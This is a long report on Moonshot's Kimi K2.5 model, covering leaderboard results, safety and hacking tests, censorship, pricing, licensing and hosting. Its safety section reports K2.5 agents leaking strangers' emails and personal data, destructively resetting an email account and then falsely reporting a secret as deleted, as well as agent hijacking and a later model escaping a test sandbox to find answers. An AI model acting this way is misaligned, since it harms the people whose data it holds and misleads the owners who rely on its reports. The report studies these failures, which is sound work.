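| Text | 22nd | 1453 | 1502 | 43% |

K2.5 did best on the vision board, where people ask questions about images. It was the top open-weight model there, 40 points ahead of the next developer's, and remained so in March. But it may have faced weaker competition there. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records Claude Opus 4.5 joining the text and web-development boards but not the vision board, and Opus 4.6 joined that one only on 31 March.

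K2.5 had a rating of 1449 for web development, well behind Anthropic's best models and practically level with Google's best. This matches its results on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored below Opus 4.5 and roughly tied with Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot's earlier entry was rated 1333, so people would be expected to prefer K2.5's website to the older model's about 66 per cent of the time.

K2.5 was never clearly the best open-weight model for web development. On 9 February, it led Z.ai's best model by 5 points on Arena's leaderboard, but its rating had a margin of error of 12 points, so the two were effectively tied. Three days later, Z.ai's new GLM-5 entered 2 points above K2.5, also effectively a tie. By March, CodeSOTA ranked K2.5 14th with a rating of 1431, behind both GLM-5 and the older GLM-4.7.

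K2.5 was less prominent in ordinary conversation. It is missing from the February top ten in MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), a bank's summary of Arena's data. In March it was 2 points behind GLM-5 and 1 point ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, so voters rated the leading Chinese open-weight models almost equally.

On 10 June, K2.5 ranked 44th on Arena's text leaderboard with a rating of 1450. Its rating had dropped only 3 points since March, but it had fallen 22 places, mainly because stronger models had joined.

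### What the votes measure

A vote records which answer one person preferred for one request. With thousands of votes, luck and individual taste largely average out, and Moonshot can't choose the requests as it can for a demonstration. But voters judge mostly what they can see, so someone comparing two websites will notice an ugly layout or a dead button and probably miss a security flaw or code that will be hard to change later. Most requests are also much shorter than the long agent tasks Moonshot trained K2.5 for.

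K2.6's lead over K2.5 varied by task. On the text board in June, it was 12 points ahead, which implies that voters would prefer its answers 52 per cent of the time. In Artificial Analysis's tests of office work with tools, its expected win rate was 77 per cent. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* that K2.6 had a web-development rating of 1529 in late April, about 98 points above K2.5's in March, which implies 64 per cent of votes.

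Thinking also made less difference to voters than to benchmark scores. On 9 February, K2.5 in instant mode had a web-development rating of 1421, which was 25 points below thinking mode, a gap close to the margin of error. In May, instant mode was on Arena's list of the best coding models for their cost. It cost less than a tenth as much as the leader, Claude Opus 4.7, and its rating of 1506 for coding questions on the text board implies that it would win about 42 per cent of votes between the two.

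In May 2026, Arena reported two biases in votes it had collected by inserting comparisons into ordinary chats. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena corrected its ratings for both. It had begun collecting these votes only in March, so they didn't affect K2.5's February ratings.

None of Arena's early leaderboards tested Moonshot's main claim about coding with vision. The vision leaderboard covers answers about images, and the web-development leaderboard covers websites. Arena opened a separate leaderboard for turning images into websites on 15 April, five days before Moonshot released K2.6.

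### Willison's tests and other hands-on reports

Willison tested K2.5 on release day through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. He asked it for an SVG drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, as he does with other new models. The model has to write the shapes as code without seeing the picture.

Willison thought K2.5 "did quite well". The pelican was good, but the bicycle's frame was questionable, and the pedals were detached from it and did not quite reach the bird's feet. Visual debugging is meant to catch such faults, but K2.5 was not shown its drawing, so the test measured how well it could write code for a picture without seeing the result. Its training on SVG files may have helped with this.

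Willison's other test, mentioned earlier, was to ask for a plan for ten parallel coding agents. They would build an add-on for Datasette, his open-source tool for exploring data, that let users upload files to Amazon's S3 storage service and kept a record of them in a database. Willison knows this software well, so his view that the ten tasks were realistic carries some weight. He gave the same request to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and published all three answers, but he didn't rank them or have agents carry out the plans.

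Two requests on one day are too few to show how reliable K2.5 is. Early reports may also reflect faults in the release rather than in the model. On 29 January, Moonshot AI removed a default system prompt that could cause "unexpected behaviours" and corrected the template's marker for the start of an image. People who ran the downloaded model on images in the first two days may have seen worse results than later users.

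There are few detailed, signed accounts of using K2.5 on real programming projects, and few signed comparisons of Kimi Code with Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. Some articles praise the model without reporting any tests. InfoQ's *Moonshot AI Releases Open-Weight Kimi K2.5 Model*, for example, calls it "excellent for front-end dev tasks" because it combines vision with coding ability.

These accounts are too few to establish what users commonly praised or complained about. The measurements by Vals AI and Artificial Analysis are more useful for judging speed and wordiness. The clearest example of errors in a long task from a named user is Sergey Alexashenko's inconsistent spreadsheet, but that was a research task for the swarm, so it is weak evidence of how a single K2.5 agent would handle a long programming job.

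## Safety tests

Moonshot AI's technical report for K2.5 covers the model's training and abilities but has no section on safety testing. It gives no figures on how often K2.5 refuses dangerous requests, obeys malicious instructions on a web page, or reports unfinished work as done. None of the criteria Moonshot names for its judge models concerns harm to other people. The company presents K2.5's CyberGym score as evidence of strength in security work but doesn't discuss what an attacker could do with the same skill.

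Moonshot's report on K2.5 includes no safety test results, though the company may have run tests without publishing them. On its page for the model, NVIDIA tells developers to test it further with data from their own use before deploying it.

### Safeguards on a downloaded model

Developers train a hosted model to refuse some requests, and they can add filters that check what goes in and comes out. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the filters. The developer can't see what that person does with the model or stop them by closing an account. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, notes that the developer also has less ability to update safeguards once the files have spread.

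The developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness that testers find after launch, but an open-weight developer has to find it before release to be sure that every copy has the fix. Moonshot's correction to K2.5's template on 29 January, for example, could help only those who downloaded the new files, and a safety fix would have had the same limit.

### Agents with email accounts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six AI agents misbehave. Four of the agents ran on K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, messages and a long-term memory. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and unrestricted use of the command line, and talked to people on the chat service Discord. Each had an owner, whose interests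 it was supposed to serve.

A researcher who did not own Ash, a K2.5 agent, persuaded it that an email problem was urgent and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash supplied the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the contents as well, Ash gave the text of nine unrelated emails.

Another K2.5 agent, Jarvis, managed a fictional owner's mailbox, where the researchers had planted emails containing a social security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number, but when a stranger asked for the full email, it sent everything, including the number. It seems to have responded to the wording of the request rather than to what the answer would reveal.

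In a third case, a researcher told Ash a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its email account, asked for confirmation and went ahead. The reset wiped the email software on Ash's machine, and its owner had to reinstall the software. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

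A false report like this could do more damage in Agent Swarm, where the orchestrator often sees only a subagent's final message. If a subagent falsely reports that it has checked a source, the orchestrator may have no way of noticing. However, Shapira and colleagues tested separate agents, not the swarm.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses rather than measuring failure rates. They also describe five attempts that failed, including one to get an agent to help forge emails. The results can't be used to rank K2.5 against Opus 4.6, because the agents had different owners and faced different requests. The two Opus agents also carried out most of the commands that strangers gave them, such as listing and transferring files. The setup is therefore partly to blame, because it gave the agents wide powers and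 left them to work out whose orders to follow.

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a shared document. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K2.6 and several other models for this weakness in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The agents worked with simulated emails, calendars and documents, some of which contained an attacker's instructions. GLM-5.2 probably resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models, including K2.6, but it was easier to hijack than the closed American models.

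A swarm gives attackers more chances, because many subagents read many pages. Suppose each of 100 subagents has a 1 per cent chance of obeying a hidden instruction, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The damage would depend on what that subagent can do. One that can only search the web might return a false answer, while one with access to a company's files could leak them.

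In August 2026, Moonshot's K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test's sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and finding the answers online, with no attacker involved (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). K3 is a much larger model with a different architecture, so the incident is weak evidence of how K2.5 would behave.

### Hacking ability

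Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model could do for an attacker if it did not refuse. Government testers have run such tests on the models released before and after K2.5. In November 2025, CAISI tested K2 Thinking, released less than three months before K2.5, on two sets of hacking tasks. In CVE-Bench, a model tries to exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench uses problems from hacking competitions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

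| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

K2 Thinking scored lower than both closed models on each test. It beat the other open-weight models on CVE-Bench, but on Cybench it scored lower than OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights were already public. Its release therefore gave attackers a more capable open-weight model for tasks like those in CVE-Bench, but not for those in Cybench.

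K2.5 was better at programming than K2 Thinking by most measures, so it was probably also somewhat better at hacking. It scored below Opus 4.5 on CyberGym, which also puts it behind the best closed models, though CyberGym covers only one part of an attack.

By July 2026, Moonshot's models could sometimes carry out a whole cyberattack. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

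The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a real company would be harder to attack. A second test used 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which is running code of the attacker's choosing. The best models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

### Refusals

UK AISI and CAISI report that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations in any of these tests.

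Refusals can also depend on how a user presents a request. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step as an agent. A high refusal rate on direct questions would therefore be weak evidence that K2.5, which Moonshot trained for long agent tasks, would refuse to help with an attack.

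CAISI's tests also covered sensitive questions about biology. The Chinese models, including K2.6, answered them more often than the American models did, and GLM-5.2 answered the least often of the Chinese models. CAISI measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate, so the results don't show how much K2.6's answers would help someone.

Further training tends to weaken a model's refusals. People can often remove them deliberately for a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model, and researchers have already done so with the original K2, which is the same size as K2.5. A company that trains K2.5 on its own harmless documents may also weaken its refusals by accident, so it would need to test the model again afterwards.

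CAISI tested K2.6 with its trained refusals intact and no added filters, as it might run on a user's own servers. CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse such models, because a determined user can remove the refusals first.

### Censorship in Chinese and English

Chinese models also refuse or slant answers on political subjects. CAISI found that K2 Thinking's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and very rarely in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, K2 Thinking was as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

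CAISI didn't include K2.5 in this test. Moonshot fine-tuned K2.5 partly on answers generated by K2 Thinking, so K2.5 probably shows a similar difference between the languages, though the size of the difference could have changed.

Counting only outright refusals can miss much of a model's censorship in Chinese. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models, including K2.6, on political requests. When the models didn't comply in English, they usually said so, but in Chinese they more often deflected, for example by sending the user to official channels or giving a heavily qualified answer. Deflections made up 23 per cent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English.

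Censorship can also be mistaken for safety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with information operations, which are organised attempts to influence public opinion. Some Chinese models often declined, which might look like good judgement about propaganda. To check, the benchmark compared how often 19 models complied with harmless political requests and with requests critical of China. K3's compliance rate was 64 points lower for the China-critical requests. Ten of the models showed drops of less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests.

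Some of K3's drop came from Moonshot's service, not the model. Its API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests before K3 could answer. If the benchmark counted each block as a failure to comply, the filter could explain up to 27.5 of the 64 points. People who run the weights on their own computers don't have this filter, so they may see less censorship than API users. The same could apply to K2.5, so anyone testing it for censorship would need to specify whether they used the API or the downloaded weights.

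### Arguments over open release

Constantin gives two reasons against open release: nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and safety researchers have warned that open models' safeguards lag behind those of closed ones. The tests of K3 support both points. Even on a hosted service, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot published the weights within days of the results.

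Moonshot responds, according to Baptista, that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. This is plausible, because a model that can reproduce a known flaw, as CyberGym requires, can help a company confirm the flaw and fix it. A closed model could do the same work, but some companies can't send their code to an outside service, so a downloadable model may be their only option.

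Open weights also help outside testers. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model and ran them on its own servers, so the tests did not depend on the developers' services. K3's weights were not yet public, and CAISI and UK AISI ran only some of their hacking tests on it because of the way it was hosted. Because K2.5's weights are public, researchers can still test it for safety even though Moonshot has switched it off.

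How much risk K2.5 added depends on what attackers could already use. In January 2026, they had other open-weight models and several stronger closed ones, although the closed models came with monitoring. In CAISI's tests, K2 Thinking was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, and K2.5 was probably better than K2 Thinking, but by an uncertain amount. Today, an attacker looking for an open-weight model would have little reason to choose K2.5 over its successors. The argument for caution is stronger for a model like K3, which scored higher in hacking tests than any previous open-weight model.

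### The change to K3.1 Pro's training

Moonshot took more care to limit hacking ability with K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed cyber-related data from parts of the training, including the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming data. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). A week earlier, China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. Moonshot had probably begun filtering the data before that proposal, since it had to train the model before launching it.

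Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test in which the model has to find and exploit software flaws. The released model solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks, while a similar version trained with the removed data included solved 90.5 per cent. Removing the data therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the 57.2 points that the new training would have added. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

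Outside tests also found a large increase over K3. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro scored 64 per cent on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, up from 41 per cent for K3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 57 per cent on that index, but it beat K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's own test with 85.7 per cent. Whether K3.1 Pro became the most capable open-weight model for hacking therefore depends on the test. Either result would be consistent with Moonshot's stated aim, because the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, and the company says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best of those.

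## Access, prices, licence and running the weights

Until the end of August 2026, Moonshot offered K2.5 through its app, coding assistant and API. People can still rent the model from another company or run the weights themselves.

### The four modes and the API

K2.5 Instant and K2.5 Thinking, two of the four modes in the Kimi app, used the same weights. A setting in each request controlled whether the model reasoned before answering. Moonshot recommended a temperature of 1.0 for thinking mode and 0.6 for instant mode, according to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face (*paol4/Kimi-K2.5*). A lower temperature makes answers more predictable because the software picks unlikely tokens less often.

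K2.5 Agent added tools for research and office work. Moonshot AI advertised annotated Word files, spreadsheets with pivot tables and documents of up to 100 pages. The fourth mode was Agent Swarm, in beta.

The API offered instant and thinking modes but not the swarm. It accepted requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so developers could often switch an existing program to K2.5 by changing little more than the address and the model's name. Frequent users of Kimi Code could subscribe instead of paying per token.

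### The price of a long agent task

Moonshot charged API users $0.60 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to its *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.5 Pricing*. Cached input, which the service had already processed in an earlier request, cost $0.10 per million tokens. This discount matters most for agents, which resend their whole history at every step.

Take again an agent that works alone for 75 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to its history. Suppose the model writes half of those tokens and its tools return the other half. Over the whole task, the model reads 5.7 million tokens, but only 150,000 of them are new, and the other 5.55 million are cached. It writes 75,000. With the amounts in millions of tokens, the cost is

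5.55 × $0.10 + 0.15 × $0.60 + 0.075 × $3.00 = $0.87.

The table shows what the same task costs on the three American rivals at their developers' standard prices in January 2026. Prices are per million tokens.

| Model | Cached input | New input | Output | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | $0.10 | $0.60 | $3.00 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.175 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $2.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $0.20 | $2.00 | $12.00 | $2.31 |
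| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.50 | $6.25 | $25.00 | $5.59 |

The price of new input for Opus 4.5 includes Anthropic's charge for storing it for reuse.

If every model used the same number of tokens, the others would therefore cost 2.6 to 6.4 times as much as K2.5. On the seven tests described earlier, K2.5 tended to use about 70 per cent more tokens per answer than Gemini 3 Pro. If it wrote 70 per cent more at every step and all of it stayed in the history, the task would cost about 1.25 dollars, a little over half of Gemini's price. Artificial Analysis found a larger gap when it ran its index, which cost over four times as much with GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5 as with K2.5.

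The saving depends heavily on the cache discount. If Moonshot had charged full price for all the input, the same task would have cost about $3.65, more than GPT-5.2 costs with its own cache discount.

### Where K2.5 is still available

Before the retirement, Artificial Analysis tracked 13 companies, including Moonshot itself, that offered K2.5 through an API. A version of OpenRouter's K2.5 page from after the retirement lists eight: SiliconFlow, DeepInfra, AtlasCloud, DigitalOcean, Venice, NovitaAI, Amazon Bedrock and Phala. Their prices range from 45 to 60 cents per million input tokens and from 2.25 to 3.50 dollars per million output tokens. At the lowest prices, with cached input at 7 cents, the cost of the example task would fall to about 62 cents. One of the eight hosts has no cache price on the page. If it charges full price for repeated input, an agent could cost almost six times as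 much there as at the cheapest host, although its listed input price is only a third higher.

More hosts may soon drop the model. Together AI stopped offering it on 21 May 2026 and Microsoft plans to stop on 26 January 2027, according to LLMReference, a website that tracks AI models. Amazon promises to keep it until at least 27 January 2027.

The remaining services don't offer everything that Moonshot's did. Amazon limits each response to 16,000 tokens. K2.5 averaged about 24,000 tokens per answer on the seven tests, and Moonshot allowed it 96,000 on maths and science problems, so Amazon's limit would stop the model before it answered many hard problems. Video input was experimental at launch and worked only on Moonshot's own API, and OpenRouter lists only text and images as input. Anyone checking Moonshot's video scores would probably have to run the weights themselves and build the video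 processing too.

### The licence, clause by clause

K2.5 has a modified MIT licence. The ordinary MIT licence, which many open-source projects use, gives anyone free permission to use, copy, change, publish, distribute and sell the software. They must include the copyright and licence notice in every copy or substantial portion of it.

Under the licence, Moonshot provides K2.5 "as is", accepts no liability for damage and gives no warranty, including on noninfringement. It therefore doesn't promise that the model is free of other people's protected material. A company that builds on K2.5 takes on that risk and can't easily judge its size, because Moonshot hasn't disclosed the training data.

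Moonshot added one sentence to the MIT licence. It requires any commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface". Willison called the result "janky". Moonshot had used the same sentence in K2's licence, with "Kimi K2" as the name to display (ScanCode LicenseDB, *moonshot-ai-modified-mit-2025*).

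A company that passes either threshold must show the name. A legal research tool with 50,000 users and $25 million in monthly revenue would have to do so, while a free game with 90 million users would not. The requirement also covers derivative works, so a company can't avoid it by training K2.5 further and renaming the result. Moonshot doesn't charge companies above the thresholds a fee or require them to publish their changes.

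The licence clause doesn't define "prominently" or specify how it applies to a product with no user interface, such as an API that other companies build into their own apps. The clause later led to a dispute over Cursor's Composer 2.

### What Moonshot released

The table brings together what outsiders can and can't get. The entries on weights, code and data follow the European Open Source AI Index.

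| Part | Published? |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes |
| Weights from before fine-tuning | No, although those of the text-only K2 are public |
| Technical report and model card | Yes |
| Training data | No |
| Training code | No |
| Kimi Code | Yes, as open-source software |
| Agent Swarm harness | No, only the tool definitions and the prompt from Moonshot's tests |

Open-source software comes with its source code, which others can use to rebuild the program. For a model, the nearest equivalent is the training data and training code, and the weights are more like the finished program. Many people therefore call K2.5 open-weight and reserve "open-source" for models released with more than their weights. A separate objection to calling K2.5 open-source is the display requirement, which puts a condition on large companies that the ordinary MIT licence doesn't have.

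The missing weights from before fine-tuning matter mostly to researchers, who could use them to measure how fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the model, for example whether its political refusals came from that training. K2's early weights are only a partial substitute because they predate all the training on images.

### Why the files take up 595 gigabytes

At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for language models, K2.5 would take up about 2 terabytes. Moonshot published most of the parameters in a 4-bit format called INT4. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the format divides the parameters into groups of 32 and gives each group a scale, a number that multiplies each stored value. If a group's scale is 0.01, a stored value of −3 stands for a parameter of −0.03.

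A trillion parameters at 4 bits would come to 500 gigabytes, but Willison found that the files took up 595. The scales account for most of the difference. A 16-bit scale shared by 32 parameters adds half a bit to each, which makes 4.5 bits. The format also applies only to the experts. Unsloth's *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF* describes the next model as using 4 bits for the experts and 16 for everything else, and the same split gives the right size for K2.5:

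- experts: 1.015 trillion × 4.5 bits / 8 ≈ 571 gigabytes
- everything else: 12 billion × 16 bits / 8 ≈ 24 gigabytes
- total: 595 gigabytes

Rounding a finished model to 4 bits can make it less accurate. Moonshot instead accounted for the rounding in the later stages of training so that the model could adapt to it, a method it had introduced with K2 Thinking. The 4-bit version is therefore the original K2.5, and there is no official higher-precision version to compare it with.

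### Hardware and software

All the experts have to be held in fast memory, because the router may pick different ones for each token. The graphics chips also need memory for each conversation's history. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, puts the total at about 630 gigabytes and recommends a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 1,130 gigabytes between them. Eight of the older H100s have 640, which leaves little to spare. Unsloth's guide to running K2.5 says that the full model typically needs at least four H200s, but four have only 564 gigabytes, less than the size of the model's files.

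Moonshot recommends three programs for running the model: vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers. Each loads the weights and answers requests through an API, and KTransformers can also run some of the experts on the computer's CPU and main memory. With SGLang, a single command starts the model and splits every layer across eight chips. The usual vLLM setup also uses eight chips, which can be Nvidia's or AMD's. One user reported on the model's Hugging Face page that neither vLLM nor SGLang could run the 4-bit files on Nvidia's GB10, a recent chip for small desktop computers.

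SGLang's guide to K2.5 includes speed tests on eight H200s, with short questions and answers:

| Simultaneous requests | Output tokens per second, all requests together | Average time to complete a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 4 seconds |
| Up to 16 | 258 | 28 seconds |
| Up to 100 | 254 | 185 seconds |

Beyond 16 requests at once, the server's total output stopped rising and each user waited longer. In the busiest test, it processed about 22 million input tokens and 22 million output tokens per day. At Moonshot's prices, a day of that use would have cost about 79 dollars, far less than a day's rent for eight H200s. The tests used the program's basic settings, and experienced hosts can get much more out of the same chips. But a company that runs K2.5 on its own server in this way needs a reason other than price, such as keeping its documents in-house.

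An individual can run the model too, but the hardware is expensive or the output is slow. Willison suggested two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, at $10,000 per computer, a setup that had already worked for earlier K2 models. Unsloth offers a 240-gigabyte version compressed to under 2 bits per parameter. It runs on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory if the computer also has about 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory for the experts. Unsloth expects about 10 tokens per second, so an answer of 24,000 tokens would take 40 minutes. Moonshot didn't train K2.5 for such strong compression, and the original model's benchmark scores don't apply to this version.

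### Why the same weights can give different results

A working model needs a chat template as well as its weights. This small file turns a conversation into the sequence of tokens that the model requires, with special markers for the start of a message or an image. On 29 January, Moonshot corrected the image marker in this file, changing the end of its name from "start" to "begin".

Hosts also choose their own sampling settings, length limits and methods of reading tool calls. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) covers hosted open-weight models in the last three months of 2025, before K2.5 existed. Hosts' prices for a model tended to stay close to the developer's own, while speed, context length and error handling varied much more. Sending DeepSeek-V3.2 requests to faster hosts raised average speed by about 90 per cent over DeepSeek's own service.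 The researchers did not test whether the answers were equally good.

K2.5's hosts also differ in speed, ranging from 9 to 48 tokens per second on OpenRouter's page. A 24,000-token answer would take about 8 minutes at the fastest and 44 at the slowest.

### Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot built a set of tests to find out whether a host runs its models correctly. It began with tool calls, after users of K2 complained about them. After the release of K2 Thinking, users also reported odd benchmark scores, and Moonshot traced many of these to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the current version, Kimi Vendor Verifier, which has six parts:

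- a check that the host enforces the right settings, which it must pass before the other tests
- OCRBench, a five-minute test of whether images work at all
- MMMU-Pro, which checks how the host prepares different kinds of image
- AIME 2025, whose long answers expose memory errors and damage from extra compression
- a test of tool calls
- SWE-bench, a full programming test that Moonshot has not published because it depends on the company's own sandbox

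The whole set takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, which is too much for most customers to run before choosing a host.

The tool-call test uses 4,000 requests, each a conversation with a list of available tools. According to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company first compares which requests lead the host's model and the official one to call a tool. Suppose the official model calls a tool in 1,000 of the requests and the host's model in 900, and they agree on 720. Precision is then 80 per cent, recall is 72 per cent and the F1 score is about 76 per cent. That would be a good result for K2 Thinking, for which Moonshot accepts any F1 score above 73 per cent. The threshold allows for the partial randomness of the model's choices, since even the official API matched its own earlier responses with an average F1 of only 76 per cent.

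The second measure is the share of tool calls in the correct format. A call to a weather tool that leaves out the city, for example, would fail. The table shows some of the results from 15 November 2025 for K2 Thinking and K2 0905, the September 2025 version of K2. Moonshot's published table doesn't include K2.5.

| Model | Host | Tool calls | Correct format | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 1,958 | 100% | – |
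| | Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% | acceptable |
| | DeepInfra | 2,071 | 86.9% | acceptable |
| | Together | 1,893 | 84.6% | acceptable |
| | Chutes | 3,657 | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| K2 0905 | Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| | DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | acceptable |
| | Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | acceptable |
| | Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| | Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

These differences are large enough to ruin an agent's work. At Together's 84.6 per cent for K2 Thinking, ten calls in a row have only about a 19 per cent chance of all being correctly formatted, if errors are independent. On Nebius, K2 called tools half as often as on Moonshot's API, so an agent there would often have answered without looking anything up. DeepInfra's two scores show that a host's result for one model is a poor guide to its result for the next.

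A host can prevent format errors, so they are weak evidence about the weights. Moonshot advises hosts to use guided encoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. Its own API made no format errors in these tests, but anyone who runs the downloaded files has to add such safeguards. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, for example, describes a developer who ran K2 on vLLM and found the first results "shockingly different" from the official API's.

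### Differences found with K2.5

*The Benchmark Gap*, a post by Fireworks, one of the hosts, gives the most detailed account of such faults in K2.5. In some requests that required a tool, the model produced the token that ends a response while it was still reasoning, and never called the tool. Fireworks describes a typical case as one failure in a hundred. It fixed the problem by blocking that token during reasoning, and says Moonshot's API does something similar. In another case, customers' software sent an empty field for the model's earlier reasoning. The template turned the field into the word "none", and the model began to respond to that word.

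Under heavy load on launch day, Fireworks' system sent empty replies marked as successful, so customers' programs didn't retry the requests. A benchmark run that day could have counted these replies as wrong answers, even though the model wasn't at fault.

Fireworks reports that it matched Moonshot's API on the verifier's tests after making its fixes. But it still saw unstable output when K2.5 combined thinking with tool calls, and it suspects the model itself is the cause. According to Fireworks, the verifier's tool-call test runs K2.5 only with thinking off, so a host could pass without being tested on the combination that most long agent tasks use.

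OpenRouter's own tests found little difference in the quality of the answers:

| Host | GPQA-Diamond | TAU-Bench (customer service with tools) |
|---|---|---|
| NovitaAI | 87.5% | 72.2% |
| SiliconFlow | 86.8% | 73.7% |
| Moonshot | 85.4% | 71.2% |
| DeepInfra | 85.0% | 73.4% |
| Phala | 84.8% | 70.0% |

The highest and lowest GPQA-Diamond scores differ by 2.7 points, or about five of the 198 questions, which is well within chance. Moonshot's own service is in the middle. These five hosts seem to have been running K2.5 about equally well by the time of the test. But OpenRouter's page gives scores for only some hosts, and a host can change its software at any time. Since the shutdown, testers have been able to compare a host's K2.5 only with saved results from Moonshot's API.

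## Composer 2 and other observed use

The best-documented commercial use of K2.5 is Composer 2, a programming model from the maker of the code editor Cursor. Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (19 March 2026), called the model "frontier-level at coding" and credited its quality to the company's first continued pretraining run. Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, which Cursor didn't name. The trade site Techzine described Composer 2 as "proprietary".

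A developer who posts as Fynn found the missing name within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that passes requests on and lets the user read them. According to VentureBeat, one request contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". In that name, "kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, "rl" is reinforcement learning, "0317" is probably 17 March, and "fast" is the faster of Composer 2's two variants. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly did the same for Composer 2.

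By the next day, Cursor had confirmed that Composer 2 started from K2.5. Co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the launch post was "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

Cursor had avoided the same question before. When it launched the first Composer in October 2025, Willison noticed that the company didn't say whether it had trained the model from scratch. When asked directly, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied that the team's main focus was reinforcement learning. After the dispute over Composer 2, Rush named K2.5 as the base model in *A technical report on Composer 2* and thanked the team behind the model.

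### The licence dispute

Before Moonshot made an official statement, some of its staff publicly questioned Cursor's right to use the model. Yulun Du, the head of pretraining, wrote that Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was "identical to our Kimi tokenizer". He asked why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence or paying fees, according to VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*. Du and at least one colleague who had also posted about the matter later deleted their posts. A company can copy a tokenizer without using the weights, so the internal name was stronger evidence than Du's test.

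K2.5's published licence requires no fees, but products with more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue must display the model's name. The website WhyOps put Cursor's monthly revenue at about 167 million dollars and reported that the name appeared nowhere in the editor. If the published licence was the only agreement, Cursor was therefore breaking it.

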